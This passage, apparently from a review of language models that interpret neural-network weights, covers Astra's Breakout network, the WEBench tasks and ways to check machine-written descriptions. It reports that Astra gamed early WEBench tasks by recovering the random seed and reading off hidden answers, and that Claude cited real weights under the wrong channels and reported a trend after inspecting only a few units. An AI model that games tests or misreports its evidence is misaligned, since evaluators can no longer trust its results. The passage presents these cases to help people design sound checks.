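Astra's Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 units in its first layer, whereas ordinary training leaves nearly every weight in use. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, which makes units act as on/off switches. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives 200(c − p − ½), where c is the column where the ball will land and p is the column of the paddle. Both are whole numbers, so the input is at least 100 if c > p and at most −100 otherwise. The output is then 1 or 0 to more than 40 decimal places, so the unit computes whether c > p. If the weight were 0.5 instead of 200, the output would be 0.44, 0.56 or 0.68 when c − p is 0, 1 or 2, and later layers could use the differences between these values. Towell and Shavlik had to steepen their sigmoids to get true-or-false conditions, but a network written as a program can have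 them from the start.

Tidy weights can't fully explain Astra's success, because it passed all 478 WEBench instances with constructed weights, including some whose units had been shuffled and rescaled to hide the design. But all these networks, like those Tracr compiles, were built from an existing program, so a short, exact description exists and the model reading the weights only has to find it.

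A trained network may have no short description in rules. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without access to any images. Its detectors for strokes, loops and bars classified 50 percent of images correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of every digit gets 82 percent right, and a trained network of the same size gets 97 percent. What the trained network does beyond Astra's rules may take a very long program to state. Short rules fit far more of the individual weights in sparse networks than in dense ones, which also suggests that training usually produces something harder to put into words than short rules.

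### Checking a machine-written description

A language model can write a convincing explanation of a network's weights without reading most of them, so the first check is whether the evidence it cites exists. Ahmed used scripts to compare quoted values with the real ones. In one answer, Claude quoted real weights but assigned them to the wrong channels. In another, it examined 10 of 78 hidden units and reported a trend that was absent from the full set.

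The next step is to change the network in ways that should have a known effect on the description. Shuffling the weights should make the description disappear. Reordering the hidden units without changing the function should change only the numbers that identify the units. Permuting the labels should move the class names with them. Any part of the description that survives the shuffling, or stays in place when the labels move, probably came from the language model's memory.

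The model should also receive nothing that gives the answer away. In early versions of some WEBench tasks, Astra worked out the random seed used to generate the starting weights, regenerated those weights and read off the hidden answers. After Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani fixed this flaw, Astra's passes on one task fell from four of five to none.

A description written by a language model still needs the same tests as one written by a person. It should predict the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, on inputs that the description's author didn't choose. Testing a claim about the steps a network follows requires intervening on its internal values, because a trained network has no design notes to check the claim against. For the Breakout program, one could copy the values of the two direction units from a state where the ball moves left into a state where it moves right, and see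 whether the paddle goes where the program predicts.

For small networks, researchers can ask the language model for a proof along with the description. Some WEBench tasks require the model to show whether two networks agree on every input in a given range, by providing either a counterexample or a certificate. A separate program can check the certificate, so no one has to trust the model that wrote it. Astra passed all 15 verification instances in which the weights alone determine the answer.
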